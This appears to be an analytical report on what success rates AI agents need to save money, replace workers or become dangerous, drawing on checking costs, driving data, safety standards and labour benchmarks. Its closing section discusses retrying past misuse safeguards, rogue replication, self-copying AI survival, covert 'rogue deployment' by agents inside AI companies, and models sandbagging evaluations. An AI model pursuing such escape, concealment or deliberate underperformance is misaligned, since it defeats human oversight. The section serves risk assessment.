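With a = 5, v = 10 and h = 60, the threshold is 25%. The formula no longer includes L, so 25% is enough even for work that would require 99.5% if nobody checked it. Retries that use few resources can lower the threshold further if the AI fails at random.

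GPT-5's fitted curve puts its task-length horizon at about 9 hours for a 25% threshold and less than 4 minutes for a 95% threshold. The thresholds depend only on the ratios between costs, so they stay the same if every cost grows in proportion to task length.

Checks are often expensive. If the check costs $40 instead of $10, the threshold rises to 75%, and at $55 even an AI that never fails saves no money.

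Repairs can also cost more or less than doing the task from scratch. If repairing a failed attempt costs r, using the AI saves money when p > 1 − (h − a − v)/r. When someone has to find and undo the AI's mistakes before starting again, r might be $90, which raises the threshold from 25% to 50%. But if a flawed draft takes less than $45 to fix, the AI saves money even if it never succeeds unaided. This may be one reason OpenAI's staff value agents that often need help. METR expects repair costs to rise as agents improve, because better agents will probably fail in more complex ways that take more human work to repair.

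### When checks miss errors

If a check catches only a share c of failures, the cost of an undetected failure matters again. The AI is worth using when its failure rate is at most

(h − a − v) / (c × h + (1 − c) × (V + L))

The table keeps the same costs and changes only the quality of the check.

| Share of failures caught | Threshold at L = 1,000 | Threshold at L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 25% |
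| 99% | 36% | 72% |
| 90% | 73% | 96% |
| 50% | 92% | 99.1% |

When failures cost $10,000, missing one in a hundred of them nearly triples the required success rate.

These figures assume that the person who redoes the task always succeeds. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can also fail. In that model, handing work to an AI without checking it can lower the overall success rate if the AI is less reliable than the worker. Suppose the worker succeeds 90% of the time and the AI 70%. By the model's logic, a worker who delegates everything has to catch 74% of the AI's errors to get back to 90%.

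Reviewers may also become careless as the AI improves, because they see fewer errors. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 80% to 95%, but its reviewer goes from catching 90% of failures to catching 50%. Undetected failures then rise from 2% of tasks to 2.5%. Something similar happens with partially automated cars, which drivers must supervise. The monotony makes drivers less attentive, and many trust the technology too much, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

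To learn how many errors its reviewers miss, a company would have to plant known errors or have a second person recheck a sample of the approved work. It can't work out that number from the errors the reviewers report.

### Mathematics, code and customer service

In October 2026, OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so the success rate was about 9%. At a 50% threshold, the model could not do this kind of mathematics. The results were still useful because a correct proof of an open problem is worth a lot and a failed attempt costs little. When the alternative is to leave a problem unsolved, the AI's success rate only has to exceed (a + v)/V.

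An earlier release gives an idea of a, the cost of an attempt. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that the text its model generated to solve ten open problems cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) read this as the cost of each problem, and pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. If every attempt cost $200 and 9% succeeded, each solution would cost about $2,150. At $2,000 per attempt, each would cost about $21,500. Both amounts are small compared with the salary of a mathematician who spends a year on a problem.

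The effort needed to check results varies more. For the August results, the model also wrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. People then only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the October papers came with code that a computer could check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers a day after the release because of a sign error.

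When code can't check a proof, experts have to read it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about its attempts at ten research problems in February, notes that the attempts are hard to verify without expert review. If an expert had to read every attempt and each took a week, a 9% success rate would mean about 11 weeks of checking per solved problem. The model would then need some way to discard most of its failures before the expert read them.

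Someone usually reviews a coding assistant's code, and automatic tests catch some errors first. The required success rate therefore depends mostly on how long it takes to read and repair the code. If reviewing takes half as long as writing, then v = 30 in the example and the threshold is 58%.

Customer-service agents often have no reviewer. The customer may not know the company's rules, and Li and colleagues found that most failed runs in their business tasks ended like successful ones. The threshold then depends on what the agent can do, since paying a large refund to a fraudster costs far more than giving out the wrong opening hours. A company can lower the threshold by limiting the agent's powers. In the example, if no mistake can cost more than $175, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time is good enough without review.

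### Driving

A driving mistake can injure someone before anyone has time to correct it. In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated the time horizon of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which requires a driver to supervise it. METR took the average distance between disengagements, when the system stops driving and the person takes over, and converted it into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways.

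The 50% horizon for driving doubled about every 20 months, compared with two to six months for software, mathematics and science questions. METR used the 50% threshold for all of them, so a stricter threshold for driving can't explain the difference. METR also assumed a constant failure rate per mile, which makes the horizon grow equally fast at every threshold. The data came from drivers who chose when to turn the driving system on, so they may have avoided conditions it handled badly.

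METR thought that Waymo, a driverless taxi company that began as a Google project, was probably far ahead, but Waymo did not publish comparable data. It does publish crash rates. By March 2026, its cars had driven 220.6 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo compared their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
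| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 |

At these rates, a human driver completes a ten-mile trip without an injury crash about 99.996% of the time, and a Waymo car about 99.9993% of the time. A car that avoided an injury crash on 99% of such trips would have one about every 1,000 miles, more than 250 times the human rate. If the crash rate is constant, Waymo's 50% horizon for avoiding an injury crash is about 980,000 miles, but its 99.999% horizon is about 14 miles. For human drivers, the same horizons are about 177,000 miles and 2.6 miles.

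The comparison has some weaknesses. Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, and the serious-injury figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, when human drivers would have had about 50. In September 2026, Waymo reported similar reductions over 270 million miles, with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes.

Independent evidence supports this. IIHS studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates behind the 68% figure as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

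The definition of a failure makes a large difference. Several companies reported 736 crashes that happened while automation was driving, and IIHS judged only 22% of them serious enough for a person to report. Under the old federal rules, one incident counted as a crash because a car scraped its underside on the ground as it turned into a car park.

Tesla's driverless taxis show how much people can disagree about this. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's AI chief told investors in July 2026 that the taxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". But *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 24 crashes in federal reports covering nearly two million driverless miles up to September. Six of those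 crashes happened in May and June, before the statement to investors.

That is about 12 crashes per million miles, three times the human rate that IIHS used. If only 22% of them were serious enough for a person to report, the rate would be about 2.6, below the human rate. Regulators have since stopped requiring reports of some minor incidents, so the true share is probably higher than 22%. The crash counts alone therefore don't show whether Tesla's cars are better or worse than human drivers. The comparison also depends on the estimate of the human crash rate. Fortune (2026) compared an earlier Tesla record of one crash per 57,000 miles with two such estimates, and Tesla's rate was about four times as high as one and about eight times as high as the other.

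A company needs to drive about 13 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars cause fewer such crashes than human drivers do. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the spring, while Tesla drove 558,000 in its best week. At those rates, Waymo would cover 13 million miles in less than four weeks and Tesla in about 23.

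A driverless car can fail by crashing or by stopping because it does not know how to continue. Somebody notices when a car stops, and a safe stop may delay the trip by only a few minutes. A taxi company can therefore accept a much lower success rate for finishing trips without help than for avoiding crashes, as long as the remote human operators who take over drive safely. Motorhead found five reports of crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla taxi, in four cases after the car had stopped or could not go on by itself.

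### Standards in aviation and industry

Aviation regulators already set acceptable failure rates according to the harm a failure could do. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on the systems of large aircraft, AC 25.1309, uses roughly these limits:

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
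| Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity cuts the acceptable failure rate a hundredfold. In the cost formula, a failure would have to be about a hundred times as costly to produce the same cut.

Nobody can demonstrate the strictest rate by testing alone, because that would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. Engineers instead combine independent parts. If two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. The aviation software standard DO-178C prescribes how developers specify, write and test a program, but does not assign it a failure probability. Neither approach transfers easily to language models, because agents built on the same model tend to fail together, and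 developers train a model's behaviour instead of writing it line by line from a specification.

Industrial standards also allow for less reliable parts. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels of reliability for equipment such as emergency shut-off valves. For equipment that a plant rarely needs, these are the limits:

| Safety level | Chance of failing when needed |
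|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

At the lowest level, a success rate just above 90% is acceptable because the equipment is only a backup. If the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once every ten years and the valve fails one time in a hundred, an accident happens once every thousand years. For equipment that works continuously, the limits range from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at level 1 to one in 100 million at level 4.

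A reviewer who catches 90% of an agent's errors is about as reliable as the weakest backup the standard allows. The valve protects the tank well because it is rarely needed. But an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day and fails on 1% of them needs its backup ten times a day, so this reviewer would miss about one error a day.

### Whether organisations let agents act unreviewed

In an August 2026 VentureBeat survey of organisations that use autonomous agents, 32% already let certain low-risk agents or changes modify live systems without human review, relying on automated tests alone. Another 24% were working towards allowing this within a year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

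The combined figure fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. Companies may have become more cautious, but the two surveys had different, self-selected respondents. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools also jumped from 31% to 59%, and a real change that large in one month is hard to believe. The August results are therefore better evidence of current practice than of a trend, and they are rough because only 140 people responded.

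Companies have reason to doubt their tests. Plumb reports that 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass those tests and then fail in front of customers in the previous year. The survey did not count how many tasks the systems had completed, so it does not give a failure rate. When asked which reliability investment would grow most over the next year, 30% chose human review, 26% monitoring of live systems and 21% automated testing.

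Examples from individual companies suggest that many let AI agents do the work but leave the decision to a person. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) describes several, but warns that most published results come from the companies themselves or their suppliers. At Duke Energy, a US utility, agents run simulations for planning the electricity grid, and engineers review the results and decide. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, gives its AI support agents some freedom in how they solve a problem but sends cases involving fraud or safety to people, so the agents don't handle the cases where mistakes would be most serious.

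DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, and people remain responsible for the final analysis. If a memo depended on 75 agents, and each was independently right 99% of the time, the memo would be right only 47% of the time. At 99.9% per agent, it would be right 93% of the time, slightly below the 95% threshold for unchecked work in the example where an undetected failure costs $1,000.

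## What success rate does replacing human labour require?

The success rate AI needs depends on whether it helps with a task, takes over a task, or replaces a worker. When it helps, a person stays in charge and uses whatever the AI gets right. An AI that takes over a task does the work from start to finish, although someone may still check the result. To replace a worker, it has to take over every task in the job, or so many that colleagues can do the rest.

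In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson notes that AI may read mammograms better than a person, but that a radiologist's job includes 26 other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient or agreeing on a care plan with other doctors. Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. AI has improved a lot since then, but a high success rate on one task still doesn't show that it can do the whole job.

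### Twenty linked tasks

Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks, each building on the one before, and nobody corrects mistakes. If an AI succeeds at each task with probability p and its failures are independent, it completes the whole job with probability p^20.

A worker could check each of the 20 tasks before the next one starts and redo any that the AI failed. If a check takes six minutes and catches every failure, and doing a task by hand takes an hour, the worker spends 2 hours checking and 20(1−p) hours redoing tasks, where p is the AI's success rate per task. The AI then saves 20p − 2 of the original 20 hours.

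| Success rate per task | Whole job succeeds with no correction | Hours saved when a worker corrects failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 8 |
| 80% | 1% | 14 |
| 90% | 12% | 16 |
| 95% | 36% | 17 |
| 99% | 82% | 17.8 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 18 |

If nobody corrects its failures, the AI needs a success rate of 96.6% per task to complete half of these jobs, and 99.95% to complete 99% of them. If a worker checks for failures and fixes them, the AI breaks even at a success rate of 10%, where checking takes as much time as the AI saves, and the labour saved rises steadily above that rate. Going from 80% to 99.9% makes an uncorrected job 85 times as likely to succeed, but saves a worker who fixes failures only four more hours.

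An AI that can't do anybody's job alone can still reduce the number of workers an employer needs. If the AI has an 80% success rate per task, the supervised job takes 6 hours instead of 20, so three people could do the work of ten. Whether the other seven lose their jobs depends on how much more work customers order once it becomes cheaper.

A threshold does matter when the employer decides whether to drop the checks. If a failure ruins only 20 hours of work, dropping them saves time overall once the AI succeeds on about 99.4% of tasks. At 99.9%, the worker spends 100 hours on checks for each failure caught, but checking is still worthwhile if a failure would cost a year's wages.

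Failures may also cluster. If the same misunderstanding ruins all 20 tasks in a job or none of them, an AI with an 80% success rate per task completes 80% of the jobs.

Hours saved may rise more slowly than this if repairs get harder as agents improve, so METR warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. In this example, cutting the failure rate from 20% to 10% saves two hours, but it would save nothing if each repair then took twice as long. METR says researchers who want to convert time horizons into hours saved need to measure how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand.

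### When one weak task spoils the product

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this kind of multiplication. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the theory, a product's value depends on the quality of each task, multiplied together, so excellent work on one task can't make up for a failure on another.

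The theory implies that the same AI reduces expected value more in a reliable process than in an unreliable one. Suppose a product is worth $10,000 if all 20 tasks succeed, and an AI that succeeds 80% of the time replaces one worker who succeeds 99% of the time. If the other 19 tasks each succeed 99% of the time, the expected value falls by about $1,570. If they each succeed 90% of the time, it falls by about $260, because the product would usually have failed anyway. A firm whose workers rarely fail therefore needs a higher success rate from AI than a firm whose workers fail more often.

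*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a worker with two tasks gets each right 90% of the time, so both succeed 81% of the time. Working on only one of them, the worker gets it right 99% of the time. Handing the other task to an AI then raises the chance that both succeed if the AI succeeds more than 82% of the time, even though the worker succeeded at that task 90% of the time.

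The remaining human tasks also become more valuable as the AI becomes more reliable. A worker's success is wasted whenever the AI fails at its part of the job, which happens half the time if the AI is 50% reliable and 1% of the time if it is 99% reliable. Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can therefore rise while automation is partial. They conclude that common measures of AI's threat to jobs overstate losses when tasks depend on each other, because these measures add up the risk to each task separately.

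These results hold only if the worker still has something to do and can use the extra time well, so they don't apply to a worker whose last task the AI takes over. Automating one task also changes how much a firm gains from automating the next. Gans and Goldfarb find that, as a result, a firm may automate several tasks at once even if the technology improves smoothly.

### Saving checks by handing over adjacent steps

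Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, add the cost of checking. In their model, a person either does a step by hand or gives it to an AI and checks the result. The firm can also give the AI several consecutive steps, which they call a chain, and have a person check only the last one. If the check fails, the AI repeats the whole chain until it succeeds. With success rates q1, q2 and so on, the expected human time is

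time for a chain = time for one attempt's prompt and check / (q1 × q2 × ...)

One of their examples has three steps. If the units are minutes, the figures are:

| Step | By hand | Prompt and check | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Considered separately, the first two steps are quicker by hand, and only the third is worth giving to the AI. That arrangement takes 35.4 minutes. Having the AI do all three in a chain takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes, because nobody has to do or check the slow first step. The firm therefore automates the second step even though the AI fails at it 70% of the time. If only the second and third steps could be chained, the AI would need a success rate of about 43% on the second for automating that step to save time.

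The required success rate also depends on the order of the steps. Demirer and colleagues consider steps that each take 8 minutes to do by hand, or 6 minutes to prompt an AI and check its output. A single such step is worth giving to the AI only if the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time. For two in a row, the threshold falls to about 61% per step, because they share one check. If the AI succeeds at each step 70% of the time, a firm would automate both steps if they were adjacent, but neither if harder steps separated them.

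As AI improves, it can take over work suddenly. In this case, people do both steps by hand until the AI passes 61%, and then the AI does both. The switch is sudden, but the time saved starts at zero and grows from there. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better AI may bring little gain for a while, then much faster gains once it is good enough for longer chains of steps.

The formula has a striking consequence for long runs of identical steps. Human time per step is lowest when the AI completes the chain about 37% of the time, whatever its success rate on each step. With the same 6-minute check, the best chains look like this:

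| Success rate per step | Steps per chain | Chain succeeds | Human time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 33% | 3.7 minutes |
| 90% | 10 | 35% | 1.7 minutes |
| 99% | 100 | 37% | 10 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% | 1 second |

Each additional nine of reliability cuts human time about tenfold here because one six-minute check covers 1,000 steps. In the 20-task job, going from 99% to 99.9% saved almost nothing because the worker checks every task. For most work, checking 1,000 steps in six minutes is implausible. Retries also have to be independent, but agents often fail the same task every time. Both problems favour shorter chains that succeed more often.

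Demirer and colleagues leave out computing costs because many firms pay a flat subscription. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive cost model, includes them. With its default prices and a constant hazard rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 5 hours costs less per success than a $150-an-hour person on tasks of up to about 15 hours. At that limit, the agent succeeds only 12% of the time. If someone reviews each attempt for a tenth of the time a person would take to do the task, the limit falls to about 11 hours and the break-even success rate rises to 22%.

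Data on current AI use fit the idea of chains. Demirer and colleagues combined lists of steps in business processes and occupations with Anthropic's data on what people use its AI for. AI-executed steps were next to each other far more often than chance would produce, and among similar steps, those with AI-executed neighbours were more likely to be done by AI themselves. The researchers used a language model to put each occupation's tasks in order, but they found the same pattern in processes that practitioners had ordered. The data don't measure success rates, so they can't test the model's predicted thresholds.

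### Freelance projects and office documents

Two benchmarks that compare AI with paid professionals give almost opposite impressions. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on whole freelance projects, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on single pieces of work from 44 occupations, such as a price quote or an insurance report. In both, human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the AI succeeds if its work is at least as good.

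| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 real projects from the freelance site Upwork | 1,320 tasks devised by experts |
| Usual output | 3D models, video, audio, designs | Documents, spreadsheets, slides |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5's success rate | 6.3% | 84.9% |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports the GDPval score, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the Remote Labor Index score. Someone might think that GPT-5.5 could replace most office workers after looking only at GDPval, or almost nobody after looking only at the Remote Labor Index.

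The gap could in principle arise because projects consist of linked tasks that must all succeed. If a project had 17 parts and GPT-5.5 got each right 84.9% of the time, it would complete about 6% of projects. Longer projects should then fail more often, because they tend to have more parts. But the Center for AI Safety found that success does not fall as the time a human would need rises. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes when a person would need hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

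The kind of work is therefore a better explanation. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that AI models are weak at combining text with images, sound and video. Remote Labor Index projects lean heavily towards such work because judges must be able to see or hear the result. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, at which models are much stronger.

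Neither benchmark covers a whole job. Both give the AI all the information it needs in one request, with no colleagues, changing goals or follow-up questions. Brand and Burnham expect that AI with near-perfect scores would shift people's time towards planning, delegating and checking, but even then would not fully automate their professions.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index are rising quickly. When it came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of its freelance projects. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%. Part of the rise comes from better conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had an hour per project, while the newest have up to 24 hours, more software and a second agent that criticises their work. Models released since then, such as GPT-6 Astra, would probably score higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that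 the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Recent GDPval results are harder to interpret. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) replaced the expert comparison with GDPval-AA, which rates models by comparing them with each other. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs GDPval-AA, rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual scale for such ratings, Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons. The ratings show which model does the tasks better, but not how often either matches an expert.

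The Remote Labor Index also shows how much work checking can take. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human judges on earlier AI models. The AI judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model. A reviewer has to open the 3D model in professional software to notice the mismatch. A client who can't do that may accept work that is useless for the next stage of the project.

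### Evidence from workers and freelance markets

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They found that AI improved gradually across many kinds of work instead of suddenly mastering a few. If the trend continues, models will complete most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, at a quality workers consider just sufficient.

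In the 20-task job, an AI that succeeds at 88% of tasks, the low end of that range, would complete 8% of jobs without correction. At 97%, the high end, it would complete 54%. A worker who corrects the failures would save 15.6 hours at the low end and 17.4 at the high end. The forecast is therefore precise enough to predict large labour savings, but not whether AI could work alone.

Demand for human labour can fall long before AI can complete whole projects. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release. Qualifications and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while the hourly rate became a better one. These changes may have happened because even an AI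 that can't finish a project alone can help clients do some of the work themselves or get acceptable results from cheaper freelancers.

Some freelance work has grown at the same time. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Neither study relates demand to AI success rates, so they can't show what success rate leads employers to start cutting jobs. OpenAI's data on its own agents include success rates but not hours saved.

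### Comparing AI with people who also fail

A person who succeeds at each of the 20 linked tasks 99% of the time completes the job without a mistake only 82% of the time. An employer who demands 99.95% per task from an AI is asking for much more than that. If both cost the same, the AI only has to match the person. By the single-task cost formula, a cheaper AI can be slightly less reliable. People often fail at long tasks, which is why the horizon in METR's data grows faster when the contractors' success rate is the threshold.

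Matching human performance on these benchmarks means scoring slightly above 50%, not 100%, because judges comparing two equally skilled professionals would prefer each one's work about equally often, and ties count as successes. GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval is well above that level, while Fable 5's 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index is far below it. But judges' preferences don't measure how serious the mistakes are. For example, an AI could write the better report nine times out of ten but include an invented figure in the other report.

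Matching a person's average may also not be enough, because organisations rely on people to catch each other's mistakes. Suppose a worker succeeds 97% of the time and a colleague catches 90% of the failures, leaving 0.3% of tasks wrong. If two copies of a model that also succeeds 97% of the time replace them, the second may share the first one's blind spots. If it catches only half of the failures, 1.5% of tasks are wrong, and the first copy would need to succeed 99.4% of the time to match the two people. An employer who keeps the human reviewer, or uses a second model that makes different mistakes, can accept a lower rate.

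Correlated errors matter across a whole company too. If 1,000 clerks each have a 1% chance of misreading a new tax rule, about ten will get it wrong. If 1,000 copies of a model have the same 1% chance but all read the rule the same way, there is a 99% chance that none gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all do. The average number of errors is the same, but the company may not survive if every copy is wrong. But it can correct all the copies at once, whereas it would have to find and retrain the ten clerks.

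Managers can usually anticipate human errors better than AI errors. They know that new employees need supervision, that tired people make slips and that someone who does a hard task well can probably do an easy one. The results for digital art and music transcription show that this last assumption can fail badly for AI. In the 20-task job, an employer who knew in advance which four tasks the AI would fail could give those to a person and skip all the checks, saving 16 hours instead of 14 with no loss of quality. Making failures predictable can therefore help as much as raising the success rate, and it would weaken the case for holding AI to a stricter standard than people.

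Liability also favours human workers. Suppose a mistake costs a client $10,000, and a professional's insurance pays back $9,000. If the professional succeeds 99% of the time, the client loses $10 per task on average. With an uninsured AI that has the same success rate, the client loses $100 per task, so the AI needs a 99.9% success rate to match the professional, unless its lower price makes up the difference. The professional's fee includes the insurance premium, and an AI company that offered the same cover could compete at 99% if insurers could estimate the AI's failure rate well enough to set a premium.

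## What success rate makes an AI dangerous?

The success rate that makes an AI dangerous depends on the consequences of a failed attempt and on whether the harm comes from success or failure. A criminal who loses little by retrying may need only one success, so an AI that succeeds 5% of the time could be enough, even though it would be useless to most employers. An AI that tries to keep itself running without human help, however, may have to avoid serious mistakes for months. In ordinary use, failures cause the harm, so a higher success rate makes the AI safer.

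### When one success is enough

For an attacker who can keep trying, the measure that matters is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. At a 5% success rate, 50 independent attempts succeed at least once 92% of the time. The table shows how many attempts an attacker would need:

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
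| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, a success costs c/q on average. Halving the cost per attempt therefore helps an attacker as much as doubling the success rate.

AI systems often fail the same task every time, so repeated attempts are not fully independent. If an AI could always break into 5% of company networks and never into the others, 50 attempts on one randomly chosen network would have only a 5% chance of success. One attempt on each of 50 randomly chosen networks would have a 92% chance of breaking into at least one. Consistent failures therefore help protect a company that an attacker has singled out, but they do little against attackers who will accept any victim.

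The same arithmetic applies to safeguards against misuse. If a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful requests, someone who makes 50 independent tries has a 39% chance of getting through at least once. Suspending the account after five blocked tries cuts that to about 5%, unless the person can easily open new accounts.

### When failures give the attempt away

A failed attempt may also alert someone who can stop the next one. If each failure has a chance d of ending the whole effort, and the attacker otherwise keeps trying, then

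chance of eventual success = q / (q + d(1−q))

| Chance that a failure ends the effort | AI that succeeds 5% of the time | 50% of the time | 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 34% | 91% | 98% |
| 50% | 10% | 67% | 89% |
| 100% | 5% | 50% | 80% |

Catching failures works much better as a defence against an unreliable AI than against a reliable one. If defenders stop the attacker after half of all failures, an AI that succeeds on 5% of attempts goes from being certain to succeed eventually to having a 10% chance, while one that succeeds on 80% of attempts still gets in 89% of the time.

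The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has them attack simulated company networks. Earlier in 2026, AISI noted that these networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Failed attempts have no consequences there, as in the first row of the table, so the results are better evidence about poorly watched networks than about well-defended ones.

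Rogue replication needs much more reliability. METR uses the term for a scenario in which an AI can get the resources it needs to run independently of people, keep them, and avoid being shut down. An AI with a 99% chance of getting through each day would have a 74% chance of lasting a month, but only about a 3% chance of lasting a year. With a 99.9% chance per day, it would have a 69% chance of lasting a year.

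An AI that can copy itself could be dangerous at a lower success rate. If each copy has a 90% chance of surviving each day, the number of copies still grows on average as long as each survivor makes a new copy more often than about once every nine days. But this assumes that copies fail independently. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and investigators who find one copy may learn how to find the others.

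In its November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR expected rogue replication to require "significant robustness and reliability" at operations much more complex than the model could handle. By mid-2026 it was more worried about a smaller step, the start of a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), based on a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start one. Agents need to succeed only once to start a rogue deployment, but they would have to keep succeeding for it to stay hidden.

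### Accidents in ordinary use

The expected number of accidents is the rate of rare, severe failures multiplied by the number of uses. If people gave an agent 100 million tasks a day, it would destroy important data about once a year even if it did so on only one task in 36 billion.

A more reliable model can cause more accidents than its predecessor. If its failure rate is half as high but people use it for four times as many tasks, accidents double. People may also trust it with more serious work, which would make each accident worse.

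A 50% or 80% horizon is almost no help in estimating failures this rare, and methods for forecasting them from small samples are not yet ready for working agents. METR observed in its 2025 assessment that agents able to solve many hour-long programming problems also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

### What evaluators count as having a capability

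OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it "can" either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or number of attempts, so a model that succeeded once in 20 tries on each of many systems could arguably meet it.

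Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it expanded the testing of its safeguards to match. When safeguards depend on whether a level can be ruled out, a few failed attempts are not enough to clear a model. If a model fails ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A model may also underperform on purpose, so a low score does not put an upper limit on its ability.

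AISI has used the word "solve" for success rates well below 50%. One of its simulated networks, The Last Ones, requires a chain of 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI called Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview the first model to solve it, after it finished 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI also reported the average number of steps completed, which was 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 got halfway on average but never finished, so it would have scored zero at any success threshold.

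*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step hack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If one success is enough, the first version of Mythos Preview reached the milestone. At a 50% threshold, the later version reached it, and at 80%, none of the three did. The difference between 3 and 6 successes in ten could easily be chance.

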